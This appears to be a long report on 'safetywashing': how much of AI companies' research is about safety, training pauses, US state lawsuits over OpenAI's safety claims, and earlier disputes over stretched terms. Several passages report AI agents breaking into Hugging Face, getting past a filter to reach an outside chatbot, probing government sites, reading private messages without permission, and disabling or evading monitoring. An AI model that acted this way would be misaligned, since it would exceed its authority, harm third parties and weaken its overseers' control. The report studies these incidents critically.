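Outside approval can also lack substance. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology accuses world leaders of lending legitimacy to company methods that have little to do with safety engineering. He recalls the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanuts contaminated with salmonella despite a certification system. When tests came back positive, its chief executive ordered staff to repeat them until one was negative, and nine people died.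 Dobbe's suggestion that AI companies would do the same is speculation, but the case shows that a certificate is unreliable if the company can choose which test results count.

### How much of the research is about safety

Research papers are harder to produce than slogans, so several groups have tried to judge AI companies' commitment to safety by counting their papers. The results depend heavily on what each group counts.

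| Count | Research covered | What counted as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, January 2022 to July 2024 | Technical work against large-scale misuse or accidents | 80 papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | The same three plus Meta and Microsoft, generative AI only, January 2020 to March 2025 | Reducing harm, or making models safer or more reliable | 383 of 2,157 papers (18%) |

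Some of the gap between 80 and 383 comes from the longer period and the two extra companies. But Strauss and colleagues also included reliability, which an engineer would keep separate from safety. When they gave each institution credit only for its share of a paper's authors, safety's share of the companies' published research fell to 16%, still above the 12% at six leading American universities.

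The same study's results are less favourable to the companies on specific dangers. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and a few other risky areas. These terms appeared in only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for authorship, they found six company papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and this one didn't cover unpublished work. Even so, a company could have a high overall share of "safety and reliability" research while publishing very little about how its product affects the people using it.

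Delaney and colleagues sorted their 80 papers by subject. The largest group, at 39%, was about making better use of human feedback. It includes preference training, which helps sell chatbots, and research on supervising future systems too advanced for people to check, which doesn't yet help sell any product. Another 24% was about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Delaney and colleagues note that there is no clear line between safety research and capability research.

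The share is smaller across the whole field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three major machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It counted 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total, and the annual share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Researchers at Georgetown University used a broad definition of safety that went beyond existential risk. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that this choice had both critics and supporters. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update with data to the end of 2023, reported fast growth from a tiny base. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers, counts ethics separately from safety, while Strauss and colleagues include research on ethics and bias in their safety total.

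Published papers can also give a false picture of what a company does. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which set out to count the companies' publications, objected that leading developers rarely publish research that would make their best models more capable. If a laboratory has 100 projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes eight of those ten but only 20 of the other 90, safety makes up 10% of its work but 29% of its papers. Publications can also understate safety work, since Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may hold back safety research that would help attackers. A company's spending on staff and computing would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see it.

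### Pauses, broken promises and warnings

Some safety work costs money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that safety researchers need the same chips as everyone else, and a chip they are using can't serve customers or help build a stronger model. In the paper's model, safety gets 5% of a developer's computing, which is an assumed figure. The argument doesn't fit research that improves the product, such as much of the work on human feedback. It fits better in three areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to pursue: building small examples of deceptive models to study, dangers that arise when AI systems interact, and designs that are safe from the start. Together these areas accounted for three of the 80 papers.

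The clearest sacrifices came in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

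OpenAI paused in August, just after its software attacked another business, but still released Astra in September. The pause is evidence that the company took the incident seriously, but little evidence of its motives. A company that cared only about money might well have paused too, because it had to find the fault and reassure its customers before regulators or courts stepped in.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The reports differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to an agent that got past a filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in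 *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected it with incidents over the summer. If the agent's contact with the chatbot was the main reason, OpenAI stopped a lot of valuable work over something that had apparently hurt nobody, which a purely commercial company would be less likely to do. If the probing of government sites was the reason, legal and political pressure alone could explain the pause.

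OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). This is the most informative of the three decisions, since OpenAI acted before the model reached the public. But a model that oversteps its authority is also a bad product. Few businesses would pay for an agent that might read their private messages without asking, as Astra did in OpenAI's simulation. Commercial motives are a good explanation for protecting customers, but a poorer one for giving up a product they want in order to protect other people. It is unclear from the reports on GPT-6.1 whether the danger to customers or to others mattered more in OpenAI's decision.

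Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A commercial motive could easily explain this change, but the change does not prove bad faith, because the company could also sincerely believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals.

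Anthropic's change to its promise shows how little a company gives up by making a voluntary pledge. It could earn trust from the promise while the time to keep it seemed far off, then rewrite it when it threatened to slow the company down. A pledge would be a credible signal only if breaking it carried a penalty or someone outside the company could enforce it. The weeks of training that both companies gave up in August are better evidence than a stricter promise would have been, even if their motives were mixed.

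Warnings of danger are even harder to interpret, because they also advertise what a model can do. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that unproven claims about AI's abilities have already helped justify rapid military adoption, on the grounds that the United States must stay ahead of China. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability invites a similar suspicion. It is a serious warning, but a security company also learns from it that the model can find flaws nobody else has found, so a developer interested only in sales would have reason to publish it too.

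A company that talked about safety only to promote its products would be less eager to publish that its model had become worse at responding to people who talk about suicide, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or that its model could evade monitoring when told to, as OpenAI did for Astra. These admissions don't make a product sound impressive, so they are better evidence of good faith than warnings about extraordinary power. However, a company might also disclose a known fault to reduce its legal risk.

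## When "safe" is a claim that a court can test

A state that sues a developer can demand internal test results and emails that customers never see. Between June and mid-November 2026, at least twelve American states sued OpenAI, all accusing it of misleading the public about safety. Their allegations are unproven. To win on these claims, the states have to show that OpenAI said or implied something definite enough to be false. Evidence that ChatGPT has hurt people is not enough on its own.

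### What makes a statement deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceptive business practices and set out its three-part test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. State consumer laws differ in detail, but many follow the FTC's approach. Florida's law, for example, requires judges to give the FTC's interpretations great weight.

1. The company made a representation, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead. The representation can be implied, since what counts is the overall impression.
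2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as parents, the question is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC generally treats claims about health and safety as material.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived. It also expects the company to have had a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it.

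Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot as "tested for use by teenagers". The claim is false if the developer ran no such test. If it ran one and the chatbot failed, the claim is literally true but misleading, because a reasonable parent would assume that the chatbot had passed. The claim is also material, since it might lead a parent to allow the chatbot. A state's lawyers would ask for the test, the ages it covered and the results.

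Now suppose the developer says "we put safety first". The lawyers would have to establish what the developer put safety ahead of, and how to measure that. Evidence that managers had overruled the safety staff to meet a launch date would help, but the developer could answer that it still spent more effort on safety than on anything else. It could also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a slogan.

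### Puffery

That last argument relies on the idea of puffery, which is sales talk too vague or exaggerated for the law to treat as a factual claim. For example, no court will hear evidence on whether a café serves the best coffee in the world. The rule assumes that customers give such talk little weight, which is doubtful when the subject is whether a product could injure their children.

Judges have dismissed some safety claims as puffery and allowed lawsuits over others to proceed. In 2004 a federal appeals court dismissed a case by investors who said Ford had misled them before the recall of Firestone tyres fitted to its vehicles. The court regarded Ford's general statements about its commitment to quality and safety as puffery. In 2015 taxi companies sued Uber for advertising the "safest ride on the road", and a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claim as puffery. He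 reasoned that a reader could take it to mean that an Uber passenger was measurably less likely to come to harm than a taxi passenger. He did not decide whether it was false. The first case arose under a law protecting investors and the second under a law protecting competitors, so neither settles what a state must prove about a chatbot.

The word "safe" can be a factual claim even without a number beside it. The FTC expects scientific evidence when a company calls a dietary supplement safe, because everyone knows that people will swallow it and that "safe" means it will not make them ill. A chatbot has no single use, so calling it safe could mean that it won't encourage a suicidal teenager, won't invent legal cases, or won't break into another company's computers. Each meaning that a developer leaves open gives the developer another way to argue that its statement was true.

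### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with a line from OpenAI's page on parental controls, "Built with safety in mind". The state's lawyers reply, "Not so." As a claim about what the designers were thinking, the line is close to puffery. But because it appears on a page that tells parents how to control their children's accounts, it may also imply that the product is suitable for children. The state could argue that parents understand it that way.

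Florida also quotes OpenAI's own definition of safety, "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This makes safety an activity, not a property of the product. It sets no limit on how much risk may remain, so OpenAI could practise it diligently and still sell something dangerous. A product can fail the engineering definition, but hardly any evidence could prove that a company was not practising safety in OpenAI's sense. But the definition may not help OpenAI much in court, because the test is what a reasonable consumer would understand, and few parents will have read it.

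Other statements are closer to fact. The state cites a LinkedIn post about ChatGPT keeping teenagers safe by default, but alleges that the free version did not check users' ages, and that parents received alerts only in "limited situations" and only if they had linked their account to their child's. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and reported that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for taking drugs, eating very little or injuring themselves. The state also cites posts that promote ChatGPT for managing users' healthcare, and contrasts them with the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax.

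Florida's lawyers discuss reliability and danger under separate headings. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, they point to lawyers whom judges fined for citing cases it had invented, and to users who got bad tax advice. They then argue that unreliability becomes dangerous when people ask about their health. An engineer would make the same distinction, though the state also puts "trustworthy, reliable, and safe" together when it describes OpenAI's marketing.

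Some of the evidence in the complaint is weaker than the state suggests. Several of the studies cover chatbots in general, and a survey of teenagers who use any AI companion cannot show that a statement about ChatGPT was false. The state also cites a finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonelier people may use it more.

The most specific promise in the case is about computing power. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to AI safety and provided only 1 to 2%. Internal records could settle this if the two sides agreed on what counted as safety work, but a developer could define the term broadly enough to reach 20%. Even if the promise was precise and false, Florida would still have to meet the third part of the test by showing that it mattered to people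 choosing a chatbot.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman has ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI replied that it was adding safeguards for minors and pointed to "industry leading protections and policies" such as a tool that predicts users' ages (Law360, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*).

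In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone. Later that month Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

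### The suits of October and November

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. In Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a commentary for a privacy professionals' association, he explains that filing separately lets the attorneys general try their cases before local juries. He uses Arizona's suit as a guide to the rest. It accuses OpenAI of

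- false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings;
- hiding design features that make users dependent, such as sycophancy;
- selling an addictive and dangerous product without adequate testing or age checks;
- offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
- failing to secure its test environments and concealing the hacking incidents that followed.

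Arizona and Idaho both accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT is a safe tool for young people that "puts safety first". FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* and Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quote the passages, which are almost identical. In them, the states summarize OpenAI's message in their own words. They can do this because deception depends on the overall impression, but they still need actual statements that created it.

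Arizona's more concrete example is ChatGPT's 13+ rating on Apple's App Store. According to the state, the rating signals to parents that sexual content, violence and references to drugs are infrequent. A court could compare that with what ChatGPT produces for users of that age, although someone would have to decide what counts as infrequent.

HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Iowa's case partly accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings, particularly to minors. Announcing the suit, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and said that the states refused to. Every product carries some risk, but parents can't decide whether to accept a risk that the company hasn't disclosed.

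The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors (Mint, 2026). They also want the company to clearly disclose its products' risks, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Arkansas goes furthest. It seeks $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

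OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that "no system is perfect" and listed parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users. The company may also have a defence based on timing. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the eight suits may predate it, according to the Associated Press report in Arab News, *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The states doubt that the new version is less dangerous. Even if it is, the improvement would not make an earlier statement true, though it could persuade a judge that OpenAI no longer needs to be ordered to change.

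Texas sued on 23 October, alleging that OpenAI had marketed an undertrained product as reliable and safe, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Oregon's suit, filed on 17 November, also covers the version for teenagers, which it alleges did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion, which is roughly one month's revenue for OpenAI. The company was earning about $2 billion a month by the spring, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

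California's suit, filed on 16 November, involves a different meaning of safety. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

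The statements in these suits differ a good deal in how easily a court could test them.

| Statement at issue | State | What a court could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Florida | What the page implied to parents | May be true even of a dangerous product |
| 13+ app store rating | Arizona | How often ChatGPT produces the rated content | "Infrequent" has no number |
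| 20% of computing for safety | Florida | Internal records | May not have mattered to buyers |
| Experiments under constant oversight | California | Monitoring logs and staffing | Most of the people at risk were not buying anything |

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas. Axios reported that each was more than 50 pages long. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of the companies' marketing materials. The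 article also says, citing Axios' unnamed source, that the FTC plans to question top executives.

The FTC's request for marketing materials matters because its lawyers can compare the advertisements with internal incident reports and check whether a company knew of a problem when it told customers there was none. The investigation is not an accusation, and the FTC may never bring a case.

### Whether liability will make the word clearer

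Developers could respond to these cases by defining what they mean by "safe". A company that advertises a chatbot as "tested with simulated users aged 13 to 17 for encouragement of self-harm" and publishes the results has a good defence against a claim of deception if the statement is true and the evidence for it is strong. It also gives parents useful information.

But the law on puffery gives companies a reason to be vague, because vague claims are often impossible to prove false. A cautious lawyer might therefore delete the sentence about testing and keep "we put safety first". Companies can also drop the word "safe". Before 2016 Uber added a "Safe Rides Fee" to its fares, and passengers sued because they thought it had exaggerated its safety checks. Uber agreed to pay $28.5 million and renamed the charge the "Booking Fee". The new name gave passengers no more information about how safe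 the rides were.

The public would lose little if developers dropped a slogan, but far more if they stopped publishing test results in system cards. The California case shows why a developer might consider withholding those results, since a state can quote them in a lawsuit. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state supports its argument with OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise.

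Saying nothing about dangers is legally risky too. Arizona and Iowa accuse OpenAI of leaving out what users needed to know, and a company that stops reporting a known danger makes that accusation easier to prove. Florida's negligence claim and California's nuisance claim do not depend on advertising, so OpenAI could not have avoided them by choosing its words more carefully. These pressures seem more likely to make developers cautious in advertisements than to make them abandon technical reports, though companies that sell to consumers may well start writing those reports with a jury in mind.

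The states could do more to clarify what "safe" means through the orders they seek than through penalties. An order that only barred OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe would leave the meaning of "safe" in dispute. Oregon asks for a slightly narrower order, one that would stop OpenAI from "misrepresenting the safety and age-appropriateness" of two named products, according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. It also wants OpenAI to disclose the harms those products pose to children. To enforce such an order, a judge would have to decide which harms OpenAI must disclose and for which ages, and OpenAI would then have to test for them.

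## Other technical terms that were stretched

Judges and regulators have dealt with stretched words before. Sellers have loosened the meaning of "green", "organic", "end-to-end encrypted", "open source" and "AI", and each time somebody who relied on the stricter meaning objected. Only some of these words regained their stricter meaning. Three conditions may help explain which ones did: a recognised owner of the definition, a test that an outsider can run, and a penalty for false claims.

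### Green

A "green" product is supposed to do less damage to the environment than the alternatives. Nobody had settled how much less, or which kinds of damage counted, so the word was easy to stretch once shoppers began looking for it. The number of "green" products launched each year rose from 60 in 1986 to more than 800 in 1991, according to E Magazine's *Perception is Reality*. Often little had changed except the label. Mobil added starch to its Hefty rubbish bags and sold them as biodegradable, but a task force of state attorneys general concluded that the bags stayed intact in landfills.

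NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*, an explainer from an American environmental group, traces the word "greenwashing" to a 1986 essay by Jay Westerveld, then a student. He had visited a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake while it was expanding near sensitive island ecosystems. Reusing towels does save water, but the hotel was taking credit for a small saving that it had a financial reason to make, while its building work could do far more damage. The forum posts on safetywashing later made much the same complaint about AI companies.

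Chevron's "People Do" advertisements, which began in 1985, showed employees protecting foxes, bears and eagles. E Magazine reports that the law required most of these conservation projects, to make up for habitats that Chevron's drilling would destroy. Chevron also spent more on the advertisements than on the projects, according to Green America's *Big Oil's History of Greenwashing*. Both publications campaign against this kind of advertising, but the man who created the advertisements said himself that they had worked, citing polls in which the public considered Chevron by far the most environmentally responsible oil company. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it presented a legally required safety report as a sign of unusual care.

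The FTC issued its first "Green Guides" in 1992, partly because buyers often cannot check environmental claims themselves (Federal Register, 2010). In the current version, from 2012, the FTC tells companies not to call a product "green" or "eco-friendly" without saying why (Code of Federal Regulations, *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims*, 2015). An unqualified claim can mean so many things that a seller is very unlikely to be able to prove them all. "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if nearly the whole product is made of recycled materials and using them makes the product better for the environment overall.

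The FTC's examples also include accurate but misleading claims. A rug maker raises the recycled content of its rugs from 2% to 3% and advertises "50% more recycled content than before". Buyers will imagine a much bigger change. A developer's claim to have cut harmful answers by 50% is just as hard to interpret without the original rate and the number of people affected.

The Green Guides are not binding, and the FTC still has to prove deception in each case. NRDC counts fewer than 100 FTC actions over greenwashing since the early 1990s. A few were expensive, such as a $4 billion settlement over emissions in 2017, but many of those listed in Vinson & Elkins' *Is Your Green Marketing Deceptive?* ended only in an order to stop. Companies can also use vagueness as a defence. When campaigners sued the bottled-water company BlueTriton for calling itself "a guardian of sustainable resources", its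 lawyers called the phrase puffery.

A 2020 study for the European Commission found that 53.3% of the environmental claims it examined were vague, misleading or unfounded, according to Mondaq's *The EU's New Green Claims Regime*. Since 27 September 2026, EU rules have banned general claims such as "green" and "climate friendly" unless the seller gives the details prominently in the same place or can show "recognised excellent environmental performance". Meeting the criteria for the EU's official Ecolabel is one way to show this, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU:s regler mot greenwashing är här*. A company that writes "climate-friendly packaging" risks breaking the rules, but it may write that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources, if that is true.

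According to Mondaq's *The EU's Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition Directive*, the rules also stop companies from presenting a legal requirement as a special feature of their product. Chevron did something close to this. Even "responsible" can be a problem, according to Miljö & Utveckling, because proof of an environmental benefit is not enough if readers might think the word also covers social matters. The same objection applies to a developer that calls its model safe after testing for one kind of harm.

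It is too early to know if the European rules will work. Mondaq's *Greenwashing* reports that France had not yet written them into national law when they took effect. A companion law on how companies must prove and verify their claims stalled in the summer of 2025 (Legal 500, *Talk Green, Prove Green*, 2026). "Green" on its own has not regained a precise meaning, and regulators have mostly stopped trying to give it one. Instead, they make sellers say something more specific.

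### Organic

Writers in the 1940s used "organic" for farming that kept soil fertile without synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. By the 1970s, American farmers' groups were certifying one another to their own standards. California Certified Organic Farmers, founded in 1973, was among the first, and several states also passed laws. The standards differed, some sellers followed none, and shoppers could not tell by looking at food how it had been grown. Organic farmers were among those who asked for a national rule, because sellers who used the word loosely could undercut them.

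Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990 and left the Department of Agriculture to write the standard for "organic". The department's first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or the use of sewage sludge as fertiliser. More than 275,000 people sent comments, most of them hostile, and the department excluded all three from the final standard, which took full effect in October 2002. The department set the word's legal meaning, but people who already used it strictly had a large influence on the result.

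To sell crops as organic, farmers must have kept prohibited substances off the land for three years before the harvest. A certifier accredited by the department inspects the farm and its records every year. A packaged food can be called organic only if at least 95% of its ingredients, excluding salt and water, are organic. A company that knowingly breaks the rules can be fined for each violation. The smallest farms don't need a certificate but must still follow the standard.

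Fraud can happen despite certification. Between 2010 and 2017, Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than $142 million of grain as organic, though most of it was not. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison. Certifiers had missed the fraud for years, and they also have a conflict of interest because the farms they inspect pay them. Even so, prosecutors could convict him because "organic" had a legal meaning and they had records to compare with his sales.

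Some farmers think the department has since loosened the meaning, for example by certifying vegetables grown without soil. In 2018 a group of them started an additional label, the Real Organic Project. They dispute what the official standard should allow, but shoppers can still look up what it says. After the confusion of the 1980s, "organic" again has a clear meaning as a claim about how farmers produce food. When Dan Glickman, the agriculture secretary, announced the final standard in 2000, he called the label a marketing tool and said it was not a statement about food safety.

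### End-to-end encrypted

A conversation is end-to-end encrypted if only the people taking part can decipher it. The company that carries it cannot, because it does not have the keys. Transport encryption is weaker because it protects the conversation only on its way to and from the company's servers, where the company can decipher it. It keeps out somebody spying on a café's Wi-Fi, but not the company or a government that orders the company to hand over a recording.

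From at least June 2016, the videoconferencing company Zoom told customers that they could secure all their meetings with end-to-end encryption, which normally means that only the participants can decrypt what is sent. On 31 March 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that Zoom used only transport encryption for video and sound, which left Zoom itself able to access them. A Zoom spokesperson admitted that end-to-end encryption was not possible for video meetings and explained that the phrase referred to the connection "from Zoom end point to Zoom end point", which apparently counted Zoom's own servers as end points.

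Experts objected at once. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that group video is hard to encrypt end-to-end because the server normally analyzes the video to select whose to send in high resolution. Apple's FaceTime had managed it, however. The difficulty gave Zoom an excuse for lacking the feature, but not for advertising it. The technology writer John Gruber (2020) wrote that the term was "not open to interpretation". Ashkan Soltani, a former FTC chief technologist, pointed out that competitors would suffer too if customers chose Zoom for a feature it didn't have.

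Outsiders could check the claim without Zoom's help. Three days later, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab published *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020). They recorded the internet traffic from their own Zoom meetings, found an encryption key in the memory of a computer running the program, and used it to decrypt the video. They then intercepted the program's communication with Zoom's servers and saw one of the servers send the key. In several test calls within North America, the key came from a server apparently in Beijing. Zoom said it had never built a way to decrypt live meetings. That may have been true, but end-to-end encryption is meant to protect customers without requiring them to trust such assurances.

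Zoom had already acknowledged that it was not using the term in the usual way when the FTC announced a settlement in November 2020. The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) describes the settlement and the commission's allegations that Zoom had misled users about end-to-end encryption and advertised 256-bit keys when it used 128-bit ones. Doubling a key's length squares the number of possible keys, which makes the key much harder to guess. But Zoom held the keys and had no need to guess them, so users could not have learned from the key length whether Zoom could listen in, even if the advertised number had been correct.

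The settlement bans Zoom for 20 years from misrepresenting its security and requires an outside assessment every two years. It does not require Zoom to pay anything, notify its customers or admit fault. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against it, thought that deception had helped Zoom win its huge new market and that the company should not keep the proceeds. The majority answered that users needed protection immediately and that a court would probably not have granted much more. The FTC finalized the settlement in January 2021 by three votes to two. Zoom later agreed to pay $85 million to settle private lawsuits over its privacy practices, including the encryption claim.

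The term "end-to-end encryption" kept its meaning. Zoom introduced real end-to-end encryption as an option in October 2020, before the FTC announced its settlement with the company. The Intercept's article and Citizen Lab's test probably did more to prompt the change than the FTC's order, although the FTC was already investigating and Zoom may have wanted to improve its position.

### Open source

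Software is open source if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, has maintained a definition like this since 1998, and most programmers accept it. The definition is hard to apply to AI because a model's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its training data, neither of which is source code in the ordinary sense. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* describes "open source AI" as having been a nebulous term until late 2024.

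Companies took advantage of uncertainty about what "open source" means for an AI model. Meta called its Llama models open source because anyone could download the weights. But the licence banned certain uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Meta also did not publish the training data.

On 28 October 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI, 2024) released its first definition of open source AI after a year of public drafting. OSI wanted at least five representatives of each group it had consulted to endorse the final text, according to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system.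 When volunteers checked existing models against these requirements, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI passed, while Llama 2 failed. OSI's website displayed a press headline that said Meta's version "isn't what it claims to be".

Meta replied that there was no single definition of open source AI. Some free-software advocates, by contrast, thought OSI had been too lenient, because a developer can qualify without releasing the training data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) argued that the definition was useful mainly because it stated clearly what is not open source, and agreed that the question of data was still contentious.

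A licence can also fail OSI's definition for a respectable reason. Meta's licence banned uses such as making weapons, and someone worried about misuse might prefer it to a licence with no limits. That supports restricting how the model is used, but it doesn't support calling the model open source.

OSI can do little to a company that ignores it. It cannot sue over the term "open source" because it gave up trying to register it as a trademark in the 1990s, largely because the phrase was too descriptive. The EU has created some pressure through its AI Act, which exempts certain open source models from some paperwork. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deny that exemption to models whose licences limit the number of users. The term's meaning is secure for ordinary software but still disputed for AI, where many people now call models like Llama "open-weight", which describes what the developer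 has released.

### AI

"AI" was a loose term from the start. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the first conference on the subject in 1955, they wanted to make machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The term has since covered chess programs, spam filters and chatbots. Sellers stretched it further by applying it to products that didn't behave this way or that relied on hidden human workers. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures looked at 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI mattered to the product.

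The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases over what it called "AI washing" in March 2024. Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, had said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, but according to the SEC it had not done so. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC said was false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

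The SEC pursued more serious cases afterwards. In June 2024 it accused the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company, of raising at least $21 million through false statements, including claims about its AI. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which had said that its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders, although most orders had needed human help. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of raising more than $42 million for software that supposedly completed purchases by itself. Prosecutors said that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

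The SEC could punish the lie in each of these cases without deciding what AI is. It only had to show that Delphia had not used the data, or that people were taking the orders at the drive-through. The term is still so loose that a company can sell a simple spreadsheet formula as "AI-powered" without much risk. Investors have learned to ask what the system does and how often a person steps in.

### The three conditions compared

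| Term | Recognised owner of the definition | Test an outsider can run | Penalty | Has the meaning recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | None for the general word | Only for specific claims, such as recycled content | Yes, but seldom used in the US, and new in the EU | No |
| Organic | US Department of Agriculture | Accredited inspectors can, shoppers can't | Fines, loss of certification, prison for fraud | Yes |
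| End-to-end encrypted | No single body, but experts agree | Yes | FTC order without a fine, then private lawsuits | Yes |
| Open source | OSI, though Meta rejects its definition for AI | Yes for the licence, partly for the data | Mostly loss of reputation | For software, but not yet for AI |
| AI | None | Seldom without inside information | Yes, for specific lies | No |
| Safety | Standards bodies, for the engineering sense only | For some specific claims | Possible, but largely untried | Not so far |

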